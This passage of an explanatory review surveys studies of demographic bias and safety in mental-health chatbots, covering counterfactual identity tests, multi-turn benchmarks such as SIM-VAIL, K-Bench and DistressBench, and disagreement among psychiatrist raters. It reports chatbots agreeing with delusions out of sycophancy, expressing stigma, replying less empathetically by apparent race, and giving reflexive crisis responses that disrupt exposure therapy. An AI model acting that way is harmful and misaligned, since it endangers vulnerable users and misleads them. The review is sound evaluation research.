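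Requiring a model to name one diagnosis can make a small difference look large. If a model put the probability of depression at 49% for one patient and 51% for another, with anorexia as the only alternative, it would give them different diagnoses every time. The models were also old, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Still, all ten configurations gave Black patients more depression diagnoses overall.

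### Replies to people in distress

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) used a trained classifier to score the empathy of replies to Reddit posts on a scale from 0 to 2. They took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added either a label, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average score stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 across the eight versions. Scores for replies from paid volunteers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

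The gaps were larger in GPT-4's replies to real, unaltered posts. Replies to people GPT-4 took to be Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to people it took to be White or whose race it could not infer. Replies to people it took to be Asian scored 5% to 17% lower. These posts differed in content as well as in the writer's apparent race, so their topics may explain some or all of the gap. However, 11 altered posts are too few to rule out an effect of race itself.

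In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini. They added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm straight" to 1,307 social media posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Control versions identified the writer as a student or a teacher, or added nothing. These controls are important because any personal detail might change a reply.

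In replies to posts about suicidal thoughts, refusals, recognition of suicide risk and offers of crisis resources differed relatively little on average between majority and marginalised identities. However, several models more often attributed the distress to hardship linked to a marginalised identity, although the writer had not made that connection. Each model replied only once to each version of a post under each of two sets of instructions, but chance variation largely averages out over this many posts. The gap could still be larger for one of the nine marginalised identities than the average suggests.

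Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer for Whom?* that the safety of chatbot replies about eating disorders differed significantly by the user's race, gender and body mass index, with body mass index making by far the largest difference. They took 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and added short user profiles that varied these traits. Three recent open-weight models answered, and Claude graded the replies for seven kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models follow a stereotype in which eating disorders affect thin White women, which would leave other people with less protection.

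The scoring gave equal weight to the seven kinds of harm, with two points for low risk on each, one for medium and none for high. A reply that strongly encouraged disordered eating but was low-risk on the other six would score 12 out of 14, or 86%. A gap of a few points between groups could therefore reflect either many minor faults or a few dangerous replies.

### A null result in pain management

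Doctors in the United States have long undertreated the pain of ethnic minority patients, so a language model could have learned to do the same. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models in November 2026. They used 50 published cases and six of their own, and gave each case eight patient identities by combining four races and two sexes. One set of versions stated the patient's race and sex, and another used a name.

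None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the published cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration. All six favoured Black patients, who received a higher pain rating or more offers of an opioid.

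The result for opioids is less certain. Of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid, the data ruled out a gap of more than ten percentage points for 229, but a gap of more than five points for only 170. The choice of model had a much larger effect. Different configurations recommended the high dose for the same White man in 6% to 93% of replies.

A pilot study showed how a test's design can accidentally produce a null result. Its cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Their answers could not have shown bias, so Young and Matthews removed the rating from the main tests. The clear anorexia cases had the same weakness because they left the models no room for judgement.

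Other tests of medical AI have had mixed results. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial bias, some of which found bias while others found little or none. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 patient profiles. The models occasionally changed a case's urgency ranking, or the tests and treatments they recommended, from one profile to another.

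A model's instructions can also determine whether a bias appears. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, asked older models how urgently emergency patients needed care. Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings differed significantly by race and sex when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned step by step first.

### Explicit labels and indirect cues

Developers train chatbots to respond carefully to words such as "Black" or "Muslim", so an explicit label may produce a more guarded answer than an indirect cue such as a name or dialect. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's replies include a question about suicide whether users write "I'm White" or "I'm Black", but only 68% do when the same message is in African American English. A test that used only labels would miss this difference. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which African American English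 led models to produce less favourable judgements even though nobody had stated the speaker's race.

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for associations that models do not express openly. They had ten models from 2025 assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two patient groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean stereotyped answers, the average score for race was 0.61. Stronger associations predicted stereotyped choices in a second task. But both tasks forced the model to choose between two groups or people, which a chatbot talking to one user does not have to do.

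Labels sometimes reveal as much bias as indirect cues, or more. In the pain study, names revealed no disparity that labels had hidden, and Claude suggested guardianship only when the label was used. Young and Matthews cite research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed replies in ways that only partly overlapped. Even the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the cue. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of patients simulated by language models, used only explicit labels, so its results may not hold where identity is implicit.

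A name can also suggest a person's age, class or religion, and it may have an effect of its own. In the pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for White men. The model rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they could have mistaken an effect of the name "Greg Baker" for an effect of race.

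Dialect is even harder to change on its own, because rewording a message can alter how serious it sounds. Speakers of the dialect would need to check that both versions express the same distress.

### How a model represents patients' gender and race

A language model processes text as layers of numbers called activations. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) investigated which activations in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, carry information about a patient's gender and race. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another.

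The model nearly always described patients with multiple sclerosis as women. Researchers recorded its activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at one middle layer when they asked it to describe such a patient. When they at least doubled the strength of these activations, the model described a man every time. Information about race was more spread out, appearing in both early and middle layers, and replacing activations at a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably.

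The researchers also used patching to assign a gender or race without writing it in the text. They gave the model 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.3 points more often for Black patients than for White patients. When the text stated the patient's gender or race, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points.

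The racial gap was smaller with written labels, which fits the idea that labels make a model's replies more guarded. But the patching result had a margin of ±5.8 points across four wordings of the question, so the evidence is weak. Other models may store this information differently.

### Age, language and country

In the ambiguous eating disorder cases, age and language had much smaller effects than ethnicity. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 20% lower for adults than for adolescents. Patients with limited English had 18% lower odds of an anorexia diagnosis than fluent speakers, but higher odds of a depression diagnosis. These results show how a model assesses a patient described in a case report, not how it would respond to a teenager.

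Few teenagers begin a message with their age. A chatbot might handle "I'm 15" correctly but fail to recognise that a user worried about a school trip is probably a child. A test can check this by comparing three versions of a message, one with a stated age, one with a hint and one with neither. Wang and colleagues based their scoring on the KORA benchmark, which covers eight kinds of risk to children in three age groups.

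McCalla and colleagues described some patients as having limited English but wrote every case in English, so their results do not cover replies in other languages. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models answered factual questions less accurately for users described as having poor English, less education or origins outside the United States. This finding is a reason to test whether safety behaviour also weakens for these users, but does not show that it does.

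To test this directly, bilingual clinicians could translate a set of messages and check that each version conveys the same danger. They would also need to check the automated judge, because a lower score in Spanish could come from the translation, the chatbot or the judge. Results should be reported separately for each language, because an average over many languages, such as the 19 in OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, could hide a failure in one.

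Crisis resources need to fit the user's country as well as their language. Goel and colleagues used a program to search replies for resources such as 988 (the US suicide line), a crisis text service or the emergency services. This kind of search can't show whether a number works where the user lives. If a chatbot gave 988 to 95% of suicidal users in both the United States and India, the search would find no gap, even though those users in India had received a US number. A better test would give each simulated user a country and count only services available there. If the user does not reveal a country, the chatbot should ask, or offer help that does not depend on knowing it.

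### When equal replies are the wrong standard

Identical replies can be unsafe when people need different things. A 15-year-old and a 45-year-old who both mention self-harm may need different services, and the 15-year-old may also need help telling a trusted adult. Wang and colleagues found that the models' safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the profile included an eating disorder. A good chatbot should show this difference, because ordinary dieting advice can harm someone with the disorder, whatever their race.

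Before running a counterfactual test, the tester should write down what a good reply to each version would contain. If the criteria are the same, the tester can compare the replies directly. Otherwise, the tester should score each reply against the criteria for its version and compare how often the chatbot fails each group.

Diagnosis is harder because some conditions are more common in some groups. Doctors in the United States diagnose depression more often in women than in men, so a somewhat higher estimate of risk for women is not necessarily a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

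odds after seeing the symptoms = odds before × strength of the evidence

If the two patients have identical symptoms, and those symptoms are equally informative in both groups, their odds should differ only as much as their groups' prior odds do. If the prior odds are 1.2 times as high for women, a model's estimated odds should also be 1.2 times as high, not six times. However, recorded rates partly reflect who gets a diagnosis. Clinicians often miss anorexia in men and ethnic minorities, and a model that relied on those rates would repeat the omissions.

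### When a difference in wording affects safety

A difference in wording affects safety when it changes the help someone receives or what they are likely to do next. Leaving out a medication or failing to ask about suicide meets this standard, but a slightly cooler tone may not. Gabriel and colleagues scored empathy as the average of three components, each rated from 0 to 2. At an average score of 0.5, a 10% gap is 0.05 points, equivalent to about one reply in seven dropping one level on one component. They did not measure whether such a drop makes anyone less likely to seek help.

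Goel and colleagues regard the unsupported explanations they found as a harm in themselves because such explanations misrepresent the person's life. Their effect on safety is less clear and depends on how the conversation continues. If a man writes that he is gay, has lost his job and cannot sleep, a sympathetic reply about rejection by his family may lead the conversation away from his debts, which are the real reason he is in danger. He may also feel misunderstood and stop confiding in the chatbot. A test could check for this by scoring whether the chatbot's next question concerns the problem he described.

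Replies with almost the same wording can also differ in safety. For example, one of two similar treatment plans may leave out a suicide risk assessment. A counterfactual test therefore also needs to score specific actions, such as asking about immediate danger.

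## Clinical vulnerability and the course of a conversation

The same reply can help one user and harm another. Suppose a user asks whether she might have left the stove on, and the chatbot replies, "You've already checked, so I'm sure it's fine." Most people would be relieved and move on, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might be relieved for only a few minutes and then ask again. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts and find uncertainty very hard to bear. Each reassurance can teach them to seek another instead of learning to live with the doubt.

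Other conditions make other kinds of support risky. Telling people that their feelings make sense is usually kind, but agreeing with someone in psychosis can strengthen a delusion, such as a belief that strangers are sending signals. A person in a manic episode has high confidence and a sense of urgency, so encouragement to follow a dream may lead them to quit their job or spend their savings. Dieting advice is also risky for people with eating disorders.

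A test that scores a chatbot's reply without considering the patient gives that reply the same mark in every case. Including the user's message doesn't always help, because a question about the stove looks the same whoever sends it. The chatbot can't tell patients apart from one such message either, but it can by the tenth time a patient asks. Testers therefore need whole conversations as well as a range of patients.

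Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) found in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* that language models such as GPT-4o, released in 2024, encouraged clients' delusional thinking. They thought this was probably due to sycophancy, a tendency to please users by agreeing with them. The models also expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions, and larger and newer models of the time had the same faults. A model might speak warmly about depression but describe a person with schizophrenia as someone to avoid, so a test of stigma needs a separate score for each diagnosis.

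### Simulated users who press for agreement

SIM-VAIL is a multi-turn test that varies both the user's vulnerability and what the user wants. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities with six intents to make 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, a fear of abandonment that leads people to keep seeking closeness. The intents are to have the chatbot confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something, become a main source of support, play down symptoms, or glorify an extreme state of mind. In one profile, a user with psychosis believes the signals he perceives are a special gift and invites the chatbot to agree.

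Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies without asking for detailed help with self-harm, violence or crime. It used each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Each conversation lasted up to ten exchanges (a user message and a reply), but ended sooner if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. An automated judge then scored 13 kinds of risk from 1 to 10, including an overall rating of how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

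The chatbots are no longer current. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were released in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were released in 2025.

Concern was highest for users with psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. By intent, concern was highest when users glorified an extreme state, relied on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with a risky action, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. One possible reason for the low OCD and reassurance scores, despite the example of the stove, is that a single reassuring reply does little harm, and the damage comes from repetition over weeks, which ten exchanges cannot reproduce. Users with OCD received more concerning replies when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky action.

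The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six intents. The chatbots' replies to these users were significantly less concerning, so a test that used only healthy users would have made the chatbots look safer.

The kind of harm also differed. Conversations about mania and psychosis tended toward overt harms, such as stigma and endorsing harm to others, while those about depression, OCD and insecure attachment tended toward dependence and avoidance. A filter that blocks dangerous instructions would do little to protect a lonely user whose chatbot keeps telling her she needs nobody else.

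### Why one ranking does not fit all patients

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage because it also played the users. When GPT-5 played the users and did the judging instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9. The researchers repeated the test this way only for Claude, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

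The averages also conceal a statistical interaction, in which the gap between two chatbots depends on how vulnerable the user is. The hypothetical concern scores below show how such an interaction can reverse a ranking.

| | Users with depression | Users with mania | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A | 3 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Chatbot B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Chatbot A is safer on average, but a clinic for people with bipolar disorder should prefer Chatbot B. A user's condition can also widen the gap between chatbots without changing which one is safer. In SIM-VAIL, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were close to the other chatbots in conversations about OCD but far more concerning than them in conversations about mania. Someone who tested only users with OCD would have found little reason to avoid either model.

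Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe across the vulnerabilities, so the interaction matters most for choosing among the other eight chatbots. However, the data can't support a detailed ranking for every kind of user, because each chatbot had 18 conversations per vulnerability and only three per profile.

### Conversations in which risk emerges gradually

K-Bench, which Vowels and colleagues released in September 2026, gives much more favourable results. Its 200 simulated patients do not try to make the chatbot fail. Of these, 160 face suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or some combination of the four, and the other 40 face none. The risk often emerges gradually over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The models tested range from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, released in 2026.

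Overall scores for the 125 configurations ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, but the combined-risk scores, which cover only clinical judgement and risk exploration, ranged from 52 to 96. Nearly all of the difference between models came from the risk exploration dimension, which covers whether the chatbot asks about triggers, past episodes, immediate danger, sources of support and the like. Scores on this dimension averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93, while each of the other six dimensions averaged over 98.

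A woman might mention that she has been drinking more since her husband started checking her phone. A model could respond kindly, recognise a possible problem and suggest a helpline without asking whether she feels safe at home tonight. It would do well on supportive conversation but badly on risk exploration.

The overall score mostly hides this weakness. The published averages suggest that the seven dimensions count about equally, so a 20-point fall in risk exploration would lower the overall score by about three points and the combined-risk score by about ten. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) had a higher overall score than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026), 97.6 to 96.8, but a lower combined-risk score, 87.4 to 92.9.

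Severity had little effect on the mean overall score, which was 96.81 for patients at low risk and 96.38 for those at imminent risk. If the whole 0.43-point difference came from risk exploration, it would be about three points on that dimension, far less than the gap between models. But the low-risk group had only 15 patients, and the average includes many strong models. The lowest score for any configuration was 82 for patients at low risk and 77 for those at imminent risk.

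No configuration was best for every risk. GPT-5.2 performed best on suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.5 on substance misuse, and Claude Fable 5 on domestic violence. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support raised the combined-risk score of IBM's small Granite 4.0 model from 52 to 70, but lowered the score in 37 of 61 matched comparisons. Giving models more time to reason before replying lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons.

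Some patients revealed several risks, and their conversations reached the limit before the model had discussed safety planning or referral. The scoring leaves out steps that a conversation never reached. This is fair when the model ran out of time, but a high score may then be no evidence of whether the model would have completed those steps.

### How the two tests fit together

| | SIM-VAIL | K-Bench |
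|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 profiles | 200 patients |
| User's behaviour | Tries to draw out unsafe replies | Reveals risk gradually |
| Main categories | Depression, psychosis, mania, OCD, insecure attachment | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse, no risk |
| Longest conversation | 10 exchanges | 20 turns |
| Release of the models | 2024 to 2025 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Score | Concern, from 1 (none) to 10 | Quality, from 0 to 100 |

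Newer models explain some of the difference in results. Transluce, a research organisation that simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, also reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on both benchmarks. It scored at least 97 overall on K-Bench in each configuration, while its concern score in SIM-VAIL must have been above 3.02, because GPT-5 had the second-lowest score. A model can therefore do very well with patients who disclose danger but worse with users who want it to agree with them.

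High scores on K-Bench are no evidence that a chatbot is safe for people with psychosis or mania, because neither condition is one of the benchmark's risk domains. Some of the patients in K-Bench have impaired thinking, but the scoring does not focus on whether the chatbot reinforces a delusion. The scores are good evidence of how models handle the four risks K-Bench covers, at least in English and with patients who gradually disclose what is wrong.

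SIM-VAIL's scores do not measure how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because they simulated only a small part of the variety among real patients. But the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail, which could push the measured risk above the true average. This adversarial design is more realistic for some conditions than for others. For example, someone in a manic episode may well ask for approval repeatedly and grow more insistent each time the chatbot hesitates.

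### How risk builds over turns

A chatbot is more likely to give a harmful reply in a longer conversation, even if the risk per reply stays constant. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10% in ten replies and 33% in forty. If the chance per reply starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is 43%. A test that scored only the opening reply would measure a 1% risk in both cases.

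In SIM-VAIL, the AI's replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The judge scored each exchange separately, so the rise was not simply due to longer conversations having more replies. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, others became concerning after the first exchange and stayed that way, and a few recovered.

In about 72% of the conversations with models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (518 of 720), at least one reply scored 7 or higher for concern and was followed by at least one more exchange. This happened in only two of Claude's 90 conversations.

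Part of the rise may come from users pressing harder as they learn what works. The researchers went back to the first reply that scored at least 7. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning, so the user's pressure mattered. They then kept the user's original message and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one. Concern in the next five replies was about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. A chatbot's own mistake can therefore make its later replies slightly worse, and correcting it early has a lasting benefit.

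Conversations can also deteriorate without an adversarial user. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2025 with 50 simulated therapy patients. The patients were, if anything, too cooperative, and psychologists noted that they shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. On a scale from 1 to 6, average scores ranged from 2.16 for the small Qwen3-4B to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored between 3.6 and 3.8.

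Scores fell on every criterion when the researchers lengthened the conversations from 20 to 40 messages, counting both sides. The judge scored each conversation as a whole, so longer ones may have scored lower partly because they offered more chances to find fault.

The models also performed up to 5% worse with patients who had severe depression or anxiety. In one case, the chatbot offered four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy, and a psychologist thought this might leave the patient unable to decide. Someone with milder symptoms might have welcomed the choice. MindEval does not test crisis care because Pombal and colleagues excluded imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations. In early trials, the models had either all responded safely or refused to engage, so those situations did not separate better models from worse ones.

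Comparisons between short and long conversations can mislead if the situations also differ. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about distress, suicide and self-harm. Models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in those with several, nearly all of which had exactly three. But the longer conversations described different situations and had their own rubrics, so they may have been harder. The researchers also had clinicians rate the safety of every reply, to measure directly whether safety deteriorated within a conversation, but withdrew the results because the clinicians agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict.

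A cleaner experiment would put the same disclosure at different points in a conversation. A tester could have a user mention hearing voices in the first message of one version and the fifteenth of another, then compare the replies. Any messages before the disclosure should be harmless, so that only the length of the conversation changes.

Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer conversations, in which trained testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to provoke Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from 2026. The testers reported at least one violation in 18 of the conversations and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. Like SIM-VAIL's scores, these figures come from deliberate attempts to cause failures, and they cover only one model.

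### Indirect signs and eating disorders

Some patients never say outright that they are at risk. A person with an eating disorder may talk about discipline, fitness or healthy eating, and each message may look like an ordinary request. The company Mpathic built a test, mPACT, around such cases. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that mPACT was used to assess six major models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025. For the suicide part, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each.

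The models generally handled explicit suicide risk well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle but critical signs. A co-founder of Mpathic gave the example of a user who asks for help planning a diet with far too few calories. A model that has learned to be helpful tends to go along with the user's goal, even though the goal is a sign of illness.

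Mpathic is paid to advise AI companies on this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. The pattern is still plausible, because a chatbot can recognise an explicit mention of suicide from one sentence but often has to connect several remarks to recognise an eating disorder. A woman might ask for low-calorie recipes, then how to stop feeling cold, and later how to avoid eating at a family dinner. Even if each answer is harmless on its own, together they could help her hide her illness.

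DistressBench includes 21 conversations about eating disorders and 36 about psychosis. By the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures, a model that handled all of them safely could still fail in up to 13% of similar conversations about eating disorders and 8% of those about psychosis.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

The models tested on DistressBench range from Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, to Meta's much newer Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best overall score, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. The median model met over 94% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and moralising, so it would have done well on a test that checked only for harmful statements, but it met only 46% of the criteria for taking steps to calm the user's distress.

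In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for connecting the user to help. Nix reported the same pattern in October 2026. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in that 35.3% and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, although it was often generic or incomplete. The remaining 5.5% offered none, or about 2% of all the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

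Failures could also be concentrated in particular situations. One model, as served by its provider, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user's distress was escalating but 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would score every empty response as a pass.

The models scored almost the same for users under 18 (70.7%) as for adults (71.0%). But Rein and colleagues warn that the criteria did not cover the different resources minors need, so the result does not show that the replies suited them. The models also did not do noticeably better in more urgent situations, meeting 70.0% of the criteria when a user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when a user was already acting on it.

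### When a standard safety response is the wrong one

DistressBench rewards a chatbot for calming a distressed user and giving a crisis line number. In some kinds of therapy, both can be mistakes. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient retells a traumatic memory in detail while the therapist helps them stay with it. The patient learns through experience that they can survive the distress. If the therapist interrupts to say "you are safe" or to draw attention back to the room, the patient may learn instead that the memory is something to escape.

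*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this therapy. The phrase "you are safe" appeared in between 34% and 42% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, used it in only 1.6% of replies but often interrupted the client's recall in other ways. Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a present emergency. When a client recalled being held hostage, it told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

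Three automated judges scored how appropriate each reply was as therapy, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The judges gave much higher marks for acknowledging the patient's distress. In the cases near crisis, three of the models scored 1.00 for this and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.90. A test of empathy would therefore have missed the problem. An average over all 250 cases would also have hidden the worst results. Qwen's average is about 0.65, and it would fall by less than 0.01 if Qwen had scored zero instead of 0.33 on the six cases of imminent risk.

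The steep fall in the last column is weak evidence about suicidal patients because it rests on only six cases, and a language model assigned the severity levels. The category was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it included the hostage memory, in which the danger was long past. The fall from routine cases to those near crisis is more convincing because it rests on many more cases, although the judges often disagreed about what was appropriate.

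BN and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training. The failures may instead have come from the models' limited knowledge of the therapy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned crisis resources inappropriately in only two flagged replies, compared with 139 for Gemini, so a model can be cautious in general and still handle most of these sessions well.

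The right reply also depends on the patient's situation. During a planned therapy session, a patient reliving a car crash may only need to be asked how strong the distress is. Someone who starts reliving the same crash alone at night, with no therapist and no treatment plan, may need help to feel safe in the present. A benchmark could present the same patient message in both situations and have clinicians write a separate rubric for each.

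## Graders and simulated patients as measuring instruments

A rubric needs a grader, and a multi-turn test also needs a simulated patient. Most recent tests use language models for both. A model in either role can work well on average but badly for one group of patients, just as a chatbot can. Researchers usually check an automated grader against clinicians, so the value of that check depends on how well clinicians agree with one another.

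### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three board-certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2. The replies answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

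The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Ratings vary because the replies differ in quality, because some raters are stricter than others, and because raters react differently to the same reply. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the replies themselves:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

The eight values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. All eight are below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. The boundaries value means that only about 9% of the variation in those ratings came from differences between replies.

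Most of the remaining disagreement came from two incompatible standards. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. C explained in an interview that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

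The experts' broader priorities also differed. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. Expert B said that there is no objective test for a good response.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. Their ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the mean for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how directive a chatbot should be. But the differences between topics are small, and the psychiatrists disagreed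 considerably on every topic.

An ICC can be low even when raters largely agree, if the replies they rate hardly vary. For example, it will be low if nearly every reply is safe and raters differ only over whether to give a 4 or a 5. This may have happened with the harm ratings. Expert C's average rating for severity of harm was 4.73, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most harm. In the rubric in their appendix, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed that rubric, C saw the least harm, and the ICC of 0.186 for severity partly reflects how few replies were dangerous. This explanation fits the disagreement over boundaries less well.

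### What an average of experts means

Suppose a man writes that he has thought about dying but has no plan, and the chatbot immediately urges him to call a crisis line. One psychiatrist rates the reply 5 because it puts his safety first. Another rates it 1 because he may feel brushed off and stop talking. The average is 3, the same as for a reply that both rate 3, so a developer who sees only averages cannot tell a disputed reply from a mediocre one. The 163 replies that rater A scored 4 and rater C scored 2 on boundaries also average 3.

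Adding raters makes the average more stable without solving this problem. If single ratings have an ICC of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For boundaries, this gives a reliability of 0.22 with three raters and 0.75 with 32. By convention, 0.75 counts as excellent, so another 32 psychiatrists with the same mix of views would produce nearly the same averages. A panel with a different mix would produce different averages, and no psychiatrist on either panel would necessarily treat a patient according to the average.

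A sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot show how common each view is. The researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and the respondents split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

The choice of standard also affects which patients suffer from the errors. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may drive away people who have little access to professional care, while loose ones may fail people in acute crisis. They recommend reporting how well raters agreed and analysing each clinical approach separately. A developer could then see that a chatbot satisfies psychiatrists like A but not those like C, and decide which standard suits its users.

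### Narrower questions, higher agreement

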